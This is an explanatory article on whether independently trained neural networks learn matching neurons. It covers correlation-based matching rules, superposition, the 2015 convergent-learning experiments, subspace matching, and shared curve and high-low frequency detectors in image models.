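# Universal neurons: whether independently trained networks learn the same units, and what that means for interpreting them

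## What it takes for two neurons in different networks to be the same

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, a large collection of numbers that start out random and are adjusted bit by bit during training until the outputs fit a body of data. Two networks with the same design and data but different starting weights usually end up about equally good at their task. To find out whether they also do the task the same way internally, researchers have compared their individual units, or neurons. A recurring neuron is one that has a close counterpart in another, independently trained network, meaning that the two become active on the same inputs.

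Interpretability research tries to explain how trained networks produce their outputs. Much of this work is slow and done one network at a time. Researchers have to redo much of it for every new model unless the same neurons recur, in which case an explanation worked out for one model may hold for the next.

Researchers use several names for recurring neurons, with different meanings. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, call a neuron "universal" only if its correlation with neurons in other models exceeds a baseline by more than 0.5. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, use "Rosetta Neurons" for pairs that are each other's closest match, however close that match is. A neuron can meet either definition without meeting the other, for reasons that depend on what the neuron computes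 and how researchers look for its counterpart.

### A neuron and its weights

The language models in these studies are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector (a list of numbers) for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer reads from this vector, called the residual stream, and adds to it. The neurons in these studies are the hidden units of the multilayer perceptron (MLP) in each layer.

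A neuron's work takes three steps. It multiplies each entry of the incoming vector x by an input weight and adds up the products, together with a constant called the bias. It passes the sum through a nonlinearity φ, a fixed function that typically turns negative values into zero or something near zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Finally the activation multiplies a second list of numbers, the output weights, and the product goes into the residual stream. If neuron j has input weights wⱼ, bias bⱼ and output weights aⱼ, a layer of n neurons computes

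a₁φ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂φ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + aₙφ(wₙ·x + bₙ)

plus an output bias that belongs to no neuron in particular. Two choices of φ come up repeatedly. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero and leaves positive numbers alone; GELU, which the GPT-2 models use, is a smooth relative of it.

A neuron's input weights determine which inputs activate it, and its output weights determine how its activation affects later parts of the model. Two neurons can therefore be "the same" in that they fire on the same inputs, or in that they push the model's output in the same direction. Most of the research compares activations.

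In a convolutional network, an older design for image models, the corresponding unit is a channel. The network applies the channel's input weights at every position in the image, so each channel produces a grid of activations per image.

### What a new seed changes

A seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released 45 additional training runs of Pythia, a family of open language models, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each seed changed the starting weights and the make-up of the training batches, while the code, settings and collection of documents stayed the same. The software shuffles whole documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, so each run sees different sequences rather than the same ones in a new order.

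Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds, apart from two unstable runs at the largest size, but answers to individual questions often differed. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, settled at about 0.5 between seeds.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, looked more closely at the same family of models by comparing the full next-token probability distributions of models trained from different seeds. Between roughly step 256 and step 2,000 of training, these distributions moved sharply apart, even though all the models were getting better at prediction. During this stage the models began to use context, each in a different way. Larger models then slowly converged again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. Agreement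 was strong on frequent tokens and on function words such as determiners and pronouns, and weak on rare tokens and on nouns and verbs. A search for matching neurons in such models therefore compares networks that do not compute quite the same function.

### Why the position of a neuron means nothing

The formula for a layer is a sum, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Take a network with one input and two ReLU neurons:

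f(x) = 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 3·ReLU(−x)

Neuron 1 fires when x is above 1, and neuron 2 fires when x is below 0. If we swap the two neurons along with their output weights, every output stays the same, but "neuron 1" now fires for negative inputs.

Reordering a layer's input weights and biases does not change a network's function if the weights through which the next layer reads are reordered the same way. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) traces this observation to Hecht-Nielsen (1990) and uses it to merge separately trained networks. A layer of n neurons has n! possible orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and the number for a whole network is the product of the numbers for its layers. The paper estimates that a network with three layers of 512 units has 10^3498 equivalent versions and that ResNet50, a standard image classifier, has 10^55109. Its upper estimate for the number of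 atoms in the observable universe is 10^82. Which of these versions a training run arrives at depends only on the seed.

Neuron 12 in one network need not correspond to neuron 12 in another, so researchers have to search for its counterpart and choose how widely to search. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) compared each unit only with units in the same layer of the other network. Gurnee and colleagues, like Dravid and colleagues, compared each neuron with the MLP neurons of every layer. Widening the search can only raise a neuron's best score or leave it unchanged.

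Two networks can compute the same function even when no reordering of their neurons gives each one an exact match. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) catalogues many ways besides reordering to change the weights of a network with one hidden layer while keeping its function exactly the same. With ReLU, one can multiply a neuron's input weights and bias by ten and divide its output weights by ten. Two copies of a neuron can replace it if they split its output weights between them. A layer can also contain groups of neurons whose contributions cancel.

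These freedoms matter even in tiny networks. Theiss and colleagues trained two-neuron ReLU networks on XOR, the task of telling whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Training from random starting weights produced six distinct solutions in two families. The researchers tabulated how similar each network's internal responses were for each pair of inputs, and found that tables from opposite families were nearly uncorrelated. This is perhaps unsurprising, since these networks solved the task with different functions. The researchers also took a single solution, added a neuron that had no effect on the output, duplicated that neuron and rescaled the copies. The enlarged network computed exactly the same function as before, but its table now resembled that of the opposite family. Networks that behave identically therefore need not have matching neurons, and only experiments can show whether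 ordinary training produces them anyway.

### The universality hypothesis

In *Zoom In*, an essay on the insides of image models, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims, which they called speculative. The first was that the basic units of a network are features, meaning properties of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a floppy ear. The second was that weights connect features into circuits, small sub-networks with an identifiable job. The third, the universality hypothesis, is the standard statement of the expectation that independently trained networks learn the same units: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

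Olah and colleagues thought the hypothesis mattered a great deal because it determines what sort of research makes sense. If it held in its strongest form, researchers could fill in "a kind of 'periodic table of visual features'" by observing many models. Gurnee and colleagues later described the same hope as a periodic table of neural circuits, which software could consult automatically whenever someone wanted to interpret a new model. If the hypothesis were mostly false, Olah and colleagues thought, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of models of particular importance to society "and hope they stop changing every year". They also considered intermediate cases, where some lessons transfer between models and others do not. They described their evidence in 2020 as anecdotal. A couple of simple detectors, such as those for curves, had turned up in several image models.

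"Universal" is a slippery word here, as two networks can be alike in one respect and different in another. Gurnee and colleagues separate four levels:

- Functional universality concerns behaviour alone. Do two networks make the same next-token predictions?
- Algorithmic universality concerns the steps. Does a transformer that learns to sort strings always arrive at the same sorting algorithm?
- Representational universality concerns information. Does every network represent how far into the text a token stands, in whatever form?
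- Implementation universality concerns individual parts. Does each network contain, say, a neuron for French text?

Neuron matching tests implementation universality. A match is also weak evidence of functional universality, because if two neurons have the same activations, the sub-networks that feed them have the same output. But two networks could use the same algorithm and hold the same information while distributing both differently across their neurons, and a neuron-by-neuron comparison would then find little similarity. Universality at each level is also a matter of degree, as the half-agreement between Pythia seeds shows for the functional level.

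Gurnee and colleagues varied the seed because they assumed this was the smallest change one can make to a training run. If so, the amount of sharing between networks with different seeds is a rough upper limit on how much to expect when the size, data or architecture also changes.

### Pearson correlation

To compare two neurons, a researcher runs the same inputs through both networks and records the activation of each neuron at every position. Gurnee and colleagues used 100 million tokens of text, Dravid and colleagues about 10 million. (Models from different families may cut the same text into different tokens. Dravid and colleagues get round this by averaging activations over stretches of text whose boundaries both models recognise.) Each neuron then has a long list of numbers to its name. For two such lists u and v, with means μᵤ and μᵥ and standard deviations σᵤ and σᵥ, the Pearson correlation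 is

ρ(u, v) = E[(u − μᵤ)(v − μᵥ)] / (σᵤσᵥ)

where E stands for the average over all the inputs. The value is 1 if the two activations rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if one falls exactly as the other rises.

Suppose a neuron has activations 0, 0, 4, 0 on four inputs, and a neuron in another network has activations 1, 1, 9, 1 on the same inputs. Each of the second neuron's activations is twice the first's plus one, so their correlation is exactly 1 even though every value differs. A third neuron, with activations 0, 4, 0, 0, has the same mean and spread as the first, but their correlation is −0.33 because they fire on different inputs.

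Li and colleagues chose correlation because it does not depend on the scale of the activations. The ReLU symmetry above lets one make a neuron's activations ten times larger without changing what the network does, so a measure of similarity should ignore that difference. GELU does not have this symmetry exactly, but there is still a decent case for ignoring scale. Later layers receive the activation multiplied by the output weights, so a neuron with small activations and large output weights can have as much effect as one with large activations and small output weights.

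A high correlation shows that two neurons' activations rose and fell together on the test inputs, but not that the neurons detect the same thing. Olah and colleagues give the example of a detector for fur texture and a sophisticated detector for dog bodies, which could correlate strongly on ordinary photographs even though they are importantly different features. The correlation depends on the choice of inputs, and would presumably be lower on a set of pictures that included many fur coats.

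### Neurons with more than one meaning

Many neurons have no single meaning to compare. These polysemantic neurons respond to several unrelated features, whereas a monosemantic neuron responds to one coherent feature. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and they found no subtle property that the three share. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed how this happens in small artificial networks. Each feature is represented by a direction, a characteristic pattern across many neurons, and the directions are nearly but not exactly at right angles. Features therefore interfere with each other, but the interference does little harm if most features are absent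 most of the time. In one experiment, a model had to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were usually present, it represented only the two most important. At 90% sparsity, when each feature was rarely present, it represented all five and arranged them as a pentagon.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler illustration with colours. Two neurons must represent red, green and blue, so the colours cannot each have their own neuron. Red is assigned the direction (1, 0), green (−1/2, √3/2) and blue (−1/2, −√3/2), spaced evenly around a circle. The first neuron's value then goes up for red and down for both green and blue. Some mixtures become ambiguous. For example, a dark red gets the same pair of values as a medium salmon. But if no more than two of the three primaries are present, the pair of values identifies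 the colour uniquely.

This arrangement is one of many, which makes matching neurons difficult. A second network could hold the same three colours, without losing anything, with all the arrows turned by 45 degrees. If the three colours vary alike, neither of its neurons would then correlate above 0.71 with either neuron of the first network. Real layers are somewhat less free to rotate, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately and so makes the neuron axes different from rotated ones. Still, Dravid and colleagues expect that a neuron dominated by one common feature should reappear in other networks, whereas a neuron that mixes many features may mix them in a way peculiar to its own network. Gurnee and colleagues similarly guessed, before their experiment, that universal neurons would tend to be monosemantic.

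### From correlations to matches

Correlation supplies a number for every possible pair of neurons. It does not say which pairs count as matches. That takes a further rule, and the choice of rule makes more difference than one might think. Take two networks, A and B, with three neurons each and the following correlations:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
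| A3 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Here is what five rules make of them:

| Rule | Pairs | Neurons of A with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Best match for each neuron of A | A1–B1, A2–B1, A3–B3 | 3 of 3 |
| One-to-one assignment with the largest sum | A1–B2, A2–B1, A3–B3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | A1–B1, A3–B3 | 2 of 3 |
| Best match, if it is above 0.5 | A1–B1, A2–B1 | 2 of 3 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, if above 0.5 | A1–B1 | 1 of 3 |

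The simplest procedure is to pair each neuron with its best match in the other network. Li and colleagues call this semi-matching. It lets several neurons share a partner, as A1 and A2 share B1 here. The result also depends on which network you start from. Starting from B gives B1–A1, B2–A1 and B3–A3, so A2 is left unmatched and B2 now has a partner.

A one-to-one assignment gives every neuron exactly one partner and chooses the pairing with the highest total correlation. For three neurons there are six possible assignments, and the best total is 0.85 + 0.80 + 0.25 = 1.90. This assignment separates A1 from its closest counterpart, B1, because pairing them would leave A2 with nothing better than 0.30 and lower the total to 1.45. For large layers this is a well-studied problem with fast algorithms, and Ainsworth and colleagues use a version of it to align networks before merging them. The drawback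 is that every neuron must have a partner, even when there is no good match. Li and colleagues imagine one network that covers human faces with six filters and another that covers them with five. Five of the six find good partners, but the sixth is paired with an almost unrelated filter, and its low score makes the networks look more different than they are. Strict pairing also fails when the layers differ in size. The soft-matching score in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) handles this by letting a neuron divide its match among several partners, and for layers of equal size it reduces to the one-to-one assignment.

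Dravid and colleagues pair neurons that are mutual nearest neighbours, meaning that each is the other's best match. A2's best match is B1, at 0.80, but B1 correlates better with A1, so the rule rejects that pair. It keeps A3 and B3, which correlate at only 0.25, because each is still the other's best match. The rule sets no minimum correlation, and the highest correlation in any table always belongs to a mutual pair, so even two unrelated networks will yield at least one. The rule can also be too strict about near-copies. B2 correlates with A1 at 0.85 but counts as having no counterpart because B1 correlates with A1 slightly better. Dravid and colleagues also tried a looser version, in which each neuron need only be among the other's top k matches, and it inevitably found more pairs. With k = 2, the table above yields five pairs instead of two.

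The remaining option is to set a threshold on the correlation itself. At 0.5, the best-match rule keeps A1 and A2 and drops A3, whereas mutual nearest neighbours drop A2 and keep A3. Gurnee and colleagues apply their threshold of 0.5 to excess correlation: a neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in another model, minus its highest correlation after a random rotation of that model's layers, averaged over several models. They acknowledge that "there is no principled threshold" at which a neuron becomes universal. In the example, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.85 would halve the number of matched neurons in A.

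All of these rules would agree if B were just A with its neurons in a different order and no two neurons alike. They disagree when the matches are imperfect, as they are in every pair of independently trained networks of any interest. Depending on the rule, the same nine correlations can show that A shares a third, two thirds, or all of its neurons with B, and the two rules that give two thirds select different sets of neurons. A percentage of "shared neurons" therefore means little without the matching rule used to calculate it.

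## Four image classifiers compared unit by unit in 2015

Li and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to find out how many units independently trained networks have in common. Their comparison bears on a long debate over whether networks use a local code, in which a single unit stands for a feature, or a distributed code, in which a feature is a pattern across many units. If a unit represents something useful by itself, other networks should learn it too, but if only the pattern matters, each network can divide it among its units in its own way.

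Li and colleagues trained four networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The networks differed only in their random starting weights, and each classified between 58.65% and 58.84% of the validation images correctly. Their design followed AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) and three further layers. AlexNet's designers had split some layers in two to fit the network on two graphics cards. Li and colleagues removed the split so that any grouping among the units would come from training.

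They then ran the validation images through the networks and correlated each unit with every unit in the same layer of another network. A conv1 unit produces a 55 × 55 grid of activations per image, so each correlation uses a very large number of values.

### How many units had a counterpart

Most of the published results compare two of the four networks, Net1 and Net2. For each unit in Net1, the researchers found the most correlated unit in Net2, allowing several Net1 units to share the same match. In conv1, these correlations ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 1. The researchers also compared the image patches that activated each unit most strongly. In each layer, the patches were nearly identical within the eight best-matched pairs but had little in common within the eight worst.

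| Layer | Units | Net1 units with no counterpart above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% |

About 80 of the 96 units in conv1 had a counterpart by this standard, but only about 30 of the 384 in conv4. The threshold applies to the raw correlation, without the baseline that Gurnee and colleagues later subtracted, so these figures are, if anything, too high.

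The matching rule probably doesn't explain the decline with depth. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, show that large layers look similar to everything when units can share partners. Two three-unit networks with zero similarity to each other can both be perfectly similar to the same six-unit network. In the 2015 comparison, though, conv4 units had four times as many candidate partners as conv1 units, and most still had no good match. Newer networks show the same decline. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, compared different seeds of four ResNet and VGG image classifiers and found that one-to-one matching worked best in early layers and worse in deeper ones. In VGG19, average correlations ranged from 0.80 in the best layer to 0.29 in the worst.

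Li and colleagues also tried one-to-one matching. Most conv1 units, especially the well-matched ones, kept the same partner. Where the two rules disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. The researchers suspected that in these cases the two networks cover the same space with different numbers of units, as in their imagined example of six face filters in one network and five in the other.

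Their supplementary material contains examples of this. They used the correlations to sort the units of both networks into clusters, and one cluster in conv2 held four units from Net1 and three from Net2 that all responded to green objects. Strict pairing leaves one of the four with an unrelated partner, even though Net2 also detects green objects. *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence* (Kapoor, Williams and Khosla, 2026) introduces a measure that avoids this problem by letting some units stay unmatched.

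Similar units could differ a good deal in how strongly they fired, a difference that correlation does not measure. The conv2 unit in Net1 that responded to horizontal lines had an average activation of 121.8, while similar units in two of the other networks averaged about 27.

Correlation also detects only linear relationships. If one unit fires whenever another is either silent or very active, their correlation may be close to zero even though you can infer a lot about each activation from the other. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the matching with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one value reduces uncertainty about another, whatever the form of the relationship. To estimate it, they sorted 60,000 sampled activations into bins and compared how often each combination of bins occurred with how often it would occur if the units were independent.

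Seven of the eight best pairs in conv1 stayed the same, and the researchers judged the results qualitatively similar overall. This supports the strong matches, which any sensible measure should find. It is weaker evidence about the many units without a match, where a nonlinear relationship would matter most.

### Predicting a unit from several others

A unit with no single counterpart may still be a combination of a few units in the other network. To test this, Li and colleagues trained what they called a mapping layer. Let x₁, …, xₛ be the activations of the s units in one layer of Net1, at one position in an image. The mapping predicts the activation of unit j in the same layer of Net2, at the same position, as a weighted sum:

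ŷⱼ = wⱼ₁x₁ + wⱼ₂x₂ + … + wⱼₛxₛ

Before training, the researchers rescaled all units to have a mean of zero and the same spread. Otherwise the most active units would have dominated the result. They then adjusted the weights to minimise

(sum of squared prediction errors) + λ × (sum of the absolute values of all weights)

The second term is called an L1 penalty. When λ is zero, the mapping can use every unit in Net1 for every prediction. As λ grows, weights that don't reduce the prediction error enough to offset their penalty shrink to zero. A perfect one-to-one match would need only one non-zero weight per unit.

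The average prediction errors for some of the penalties they tried were:

| Layer | No penalty | λ = 0.0001 | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 0.170 | 0.162 | 0.172 | 0.517 |
| conv2 | 0.372 | 0.337 | 0.392 | 0.514 |
| conv3 | 0.434 | 0.383 | 0.462 | 0.496 |
| conv4 | 0.478 | 0.423 | 0.477 | 0.488 |
| conv5 | 0.484 | 0.439 | 0.436 | 0.477 |

In the first two layers, a penalty of 0.001 set most of the weights to zero and barely raised the error. For conv1, the researchers chose a penalty of about 0.0025. The mapping then used an average of 4.7 Net1 units to predict each Net2 unit, with an error of 0.235. For conv2, with a penalty of 0.001, it used an average of 2.5 units.

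These small groups of units only partly predict their target units. The largest penalty in the table should leave hardly any weights, and it produced an error of around 0.5 in every layer, so 0.5 is roughly the error of a mapping that predicts nothing. On that scale, the 4.7 units in conv1 account for a little over half of the variation in the unit they predict, and the 2.5 units in conv2 account for only about a fifth. Using all 256 units in conv2 improves the prediction only slightly.

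The method failed in the deeper layers. Even with no penalty, the errors for conv4 and conv5 were about as high as if the mapping had predicted nothing. Li and colleagues wrote that they did not fully understand why, and they drew no conclusions about conv3 to conv5. Either the networks had learned different things in those layers, or the training of the mapping had gone wrong.

The training may have been at least partly to blame, because in every layer the table shows a lower error with a small penalty than with none. A penalty restricts the choice of weights, so it should not lower the error on the data used for fitting. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, also blame the training, which they think got stuck in poor solutions. They started instead from the least-squares solution, the linear map with the smallest squared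 error, which a formula gives directly.

They also used a different test. They fed one network's activations through a linear map into the later layers of another, and trained the map so that the combined network classified images well. This worked at every depth they tried in three kinds of image classifier, and even the worst combinations kept 80% of the second network's accuracy. So the deeper layers of networks with different seeds do hold much of the same information.

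However, that information does not seem to be held in small groups of matching units. Csiszárik and colleagues fitted maps to the activations alone, as Li and colleagues had done, and used an L1 penalty to remove weights. Accuracy dropped sharply once 80 to 90% of the weights were zero. The 2015 mappings were even sparser, with about 95% of the weights at zero when they used 4.7 of 96 units and about 99% when they used 2.5 of 256.

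### A mix of local and slightly distributed codes

Li and colleagues related their results to the old debate over local and distributed codes. Units with a good one-to-one match suggest a local code, because each was important or independent enough for another network to learn it too. Other units have no such match but can be predicted from a few units in the other network. These suggest a "slightly distributed" code, in which small groups of units share a small space and each network divides that space differently. If prediction had required nearly all the units in a layer, they would have called the code fully distributed. They concluded that the first two layers use a mix of local and slightly distributed codes.

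When they grouped conv1 units by their weights in the mapping, the clusters fit this account. Most of the smallest clusters contained one unit from each network, and some larger ones contained four units from each, which appeared to span the same four-dimensional space. The evidence for local codes in conv1 is strong, since most units there have a recognisable counterpart, but it is much weaker for small shared groups in conv2, where the mapping explained little of each unit's activity.

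### Matching groups of neurons by the space they span

Three years later, *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea of shared groups more rigorously. Although John Hopcroft co-wrote both papers, the later one describes the earlier methods for comparing groups as "somewhat heuristic" and replaces them with an exact definition of a match.

Each neuron again has a list of activations, one for every input. The span of a group of neurons is the set of all lists that can be made by adding multiples of the group's lists. The next layer receives only weighted sums of activations, so two groups with the same span can provide it with the same sums.

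A group X in one network and a group Y in another form an ε-approximate match if two conditions hold:

1. For every neuron in X, some weighted sum of the neurons in Y reproduces its activations with an error of at most ε times their length (the square root of the sum of their squares).
2. The same is true of every neuron in Y and the neurons in X.

With ε = 0, the two spans must be identical. Suppose there are only two inputs. Neurons x₁ and x₂ in the first network have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) on them, and y₁ and y₂ in the second have (1, 0) and (1, 1). Then x₁ matches y₁, but x₂ and y₂ do not match by themselves because neither is a multiple of the other. Since y₂ equals x₁ + x₂ and x₂ equals y₂ − y₁, x₁ and x₂ as a group match y₁ and y₂ as a group.

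Wang and colleagues first measured the maximum match, the largest pair of groups that satisfies the definition. To find it, their algorithm starts with all the neurons in both layers and removes any that the other network's remaining neurons cannot reproduce. Each removal can make other neurons impossible to reproduce, so the algorithm repeats this step until no more need removing. The similarity of two layers is the fraction of their neurons that remain. The researchers also measured the size of the simple matches, which cannot be built by combining smaller ones. Many simple matches with one neuron in each group would mean that the networks were alike neuron by neuron.

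The researchers trained VGG and ResNet classifiers on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, using five seeds for each experiment. Similarity was very low in most convolutional layers and almost zero in the deep networks. It was higher near the input and often near the output, but the researchers thought that neither result showed much about what the networks had learned. Accurate networks must give similar outputs, so their last layers must be similar too. The first layers have few parameters and occupy a low-dimensional space, which makes matches easier. Even in these layers, there were very few matches between small groups of neurons. The researchers concluded that "almost no single neuron (or a small set of neurons)" learns a similar representation.

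This confirms the 2015 finding that most units in the middle layers had no counterpart. It seems to contradict the finding that 83% of first-layer units had one, but much of that disagreement comes from different standards for a match. If two neurons have a correlation of ρ, the best prediction of one from the other leaves an error of √(1 − ρ²) times the length of the predicted neuron's activation vector, measured from its mean. A correlation of 0.5 leaves an error of 0.87 times that length. An error of 0.5 requires a correlation of 0.87, and an error of 0.3 requires 0.95. (Wang and colleagues did not subtract the means, so the conversion is approximate.) Many of the 2015 counterparts would fail such a test at any strict tolerance.

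The sparse mappings would fail it too. The 4.7 units in conv1 left nearly half of the squared activation unexplained, which corresponds to an ε of almost 0.7. The 2018 results therefore do little to weaken the finding that early units have recognisable counterparts, but they suggest that small groups of units span only loosely similar spaces in different networks.

Wang and colleagues were unsure whether the networks had learned completely different representations or subspace matching was the wrong way to compare them. They also found some similarity between two untrained networks, which they attributed to the starting weights coming from the same distribution.

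Johnson (2019), in *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations*, argued for the second possibility, on the grounds that two networks can give identical outputs without any match in their hidden layers. Johnson's numerical example does not work as printed because its two networks give different outputs, but it is easy to construct one that does. On the inputs −1, 0 and 1, the networks ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) and ReLU(x + 1) − 1 both return their input unchanged. The first network's two hidden neurons have activations (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0), and the second's single hidden neuron has (0, 1, 2). No weighted sum of the first two lists gives the third, and neither of the first two is a multiple of the third.

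The example is sound but is a poor objection to the measure, because the two networks work differently inside and a comparison of hidden layers should show that. Johnson also argued that unmatched representations may still be equivalent because their spans have the same number of dimensions. By that standard, any two lines would count as the same representation, whatever the neurons responded to.

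Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, offer better evidence that subspace matching misses something. They trained ten networks with the same ten-layer architecture on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights, then tested how often similarity measures could match each layer of one network to the corresponding layer of another. Their own measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), was right 99.3% of the time. It compares how similarly each network responds to each pair of images, and gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. Linear regression, which like subspace matching tests whether weighted sums of one layer's neurons reproduce the other's, was right 45.4% of the time.

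Their analysis also suggests that the neurons match so badly because the networks shared mainly the few directions in which activity varied most, and there were far fewer of these than neurons. In the last hidden layer, which has 64 units, two networks shared only about ten directions, the same as the number of classes. A neuron whose activity lies largely outside the shared directions will have no close match in the other network, even if the two networks match completely within them.

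## Units that recur across image models of different design

The networks in these comparisons had the same architecture and training task, and differed mainly in their seeds. Some units also recur across networks with different architectures or tasks, though such networks should have even fewer units in common. Olah and colleagues found a few by taking features they already understood in one image classifier and looking for them in others. *Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023) instead used an algorithm to search eight models for matching units, regardless of what those units responded to.

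### Curve detectors

Before claiming that two networks share a curve detector, researchers have to show that a unit detects curves rather than something that tends to accompany them. Most of the work therefore went into a single network, InceptionV1. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten units in one of its early layers, each of which fires on curves of a particular orientation. They used feature visualisation, which starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until a unit fires as strongly as possible. The resulting pictures showed curves. This is evidence about what causes the unit to fire, which a correlation on photographs cannot provide.

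The researchers also examined how one unit responded to ordinary images. Without seeing the activations, Nick Cammarata sorted over 800 of these images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and images with no curve. When the unit fired strongly, the image reliably contained a suitable curve. Usually it fired weakly or not at all, and its weak responses were harder to interpret. Weighted by activation, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's activity. The researchers attributed the rest to noise and labelling errors, since many of the other images contained faint curves.

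Drawings let the researchers vary one property at a time. Some simple drawn curves raised a unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. As the researchers rotated an image, one unit's response faded and that of the unit with the next orientation rose. In *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), they worked out the units' algorithm from InceptionV1's weights and used it to build curve detectors by hand. These responded to drawn curves in roughly the same way as the trained ones.

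There is much less evidence from other networks. Olah and colleagues showed visualisations of curve detectors from AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50 beside those from InceptionV1. They also reported that some low-level features recurred in networks trained on Places365, a set of scene photographs, rather than on ImageNet. Cammarata and colleagues wrote that every vision model they had explored in detail contained curve detectors, but left the comparison between models for a separate article.

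Curve detectors in many models, including some trained on Places365, also respond weakly to short lines at right angles to the curve. Nobody knows why, though researchers have listed several possible explanations, such as the spokes of wheels. Because nobody was looking for this shared quirk, it is arguably better evidence that the models learn the same units than their shared preference for curves, which an observer might expect to find.

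### High-low frequency detectors

The most thorough comparison is in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), which describes fifteen units in InceptionV1 that fire when one side of a small region contains fine texture and the other side is smooth or coarse. This often happens where an object in focus meets a blurred background. The researchers had not expected such units. They found similar ones in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, and paired each with the InceptionV1 unit whose visualisation looked most like it. In all four networks, the units were between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers, and together they covered every orientation.

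The researchers also compared how the networks construct these units. In InceptionV1, all the detectors take their input from the same two groups of earlier units, one for fine textures and one for coarse textures. A detector's weights from the fine-texture group are positive on one side of its region and negative on the other, and its weights from the coarse-texture group have the opposite signs. The researchers confirmed the two groups with non-negative matrix factorisation, which breaks a table of weights into a few recurring patterns.

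The same analysis of AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50 again produced one fine-texture and one coarse-texture pattern. InceptionV1 passes information between the two layers through a narrow bottleneck, which could have caused this arrangement, but the researchers note that the result also holds in models without the bottleneck. They had asked for the two strongest patterns, so finding two is not significant, but nothing in the method forces one to be fine and the other coarse. Two units built from the same parts in the same arrangement probably compute much the same thing, so the result partly answers Olah and colleagues' worry about a fur detector that merely correlates with a dog detector.

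The researchers showed that some units recur, but not how many of a network's units do, because they looked for features they already had in mind. They matched units by eye, without a numerical score or a chance baseline, and their tuning experiments covered only InceptionV1. In the version of AlexNet trained on Places365, they found only "some candidate" high-low frequency detectors, in three orientations. Even within one network, naming a unit can require judgement. One unit in a later layer of InceptionV1 looked like a curve detector with odd secondary responses until Cammarata and colleagues noticed that it fired on the rims of cups and pans seen at an angle.

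Both features also belong to early layers, where networks with different seeds match best anyway. Olah and colleagues left open whether such features were "the exception or the rule". Inspecting single units can also miss features that several units represent jointly. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found that at least some seemingly uninterpretable units in that network's early layers help represent interpretable features.

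Olah and colleagues proposed a harder test. They thought that finding a feature in artificial networks and then in animals would be extremely strong evidence for universality, and some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) comes fairly close to providing this evidence. Many neurons in the mouse visual cortex respond to a region with two parts, responding best to a fixed pattern in one part and to any patch of a certain texture in the other. In 76.5% of the neurons, the preferred texture had finer detail than the fixed pattern. The researchers note the close parallel with high-low frequency detectors, but it is not exact, because the InceptionV1 units respond to texture in general on both sides. A resemblance between mice and classifiers is also only indirect evidence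 about whether two classifiers have matching units.

### How Rosetta Neurons searched eight models

Dravid and colleagues did not choose the features in advance. They compared three generators, which produce pictures, with five discriminative models, which take pictures as input:

| Model | Type | Training |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-XL | generator | ImageNet |
| StyleGAN2 | generator | photographs of cats or of horses, in separate versions |
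| BigGAN | generator | ImageNet |
| ResNet50 | convolutional network | ImageNet, with class labels |
| DINO-ResNet50 | convolutional network | ImageNet, without labels |
| DINO-ViT | vision transformer | ImageNet, without labels |
| MAE | vision transformer | ImageNet, filling in hidden parts of pictures |
| CLIP-ResNet50 | convolutional network | pictures from the web with their captions |

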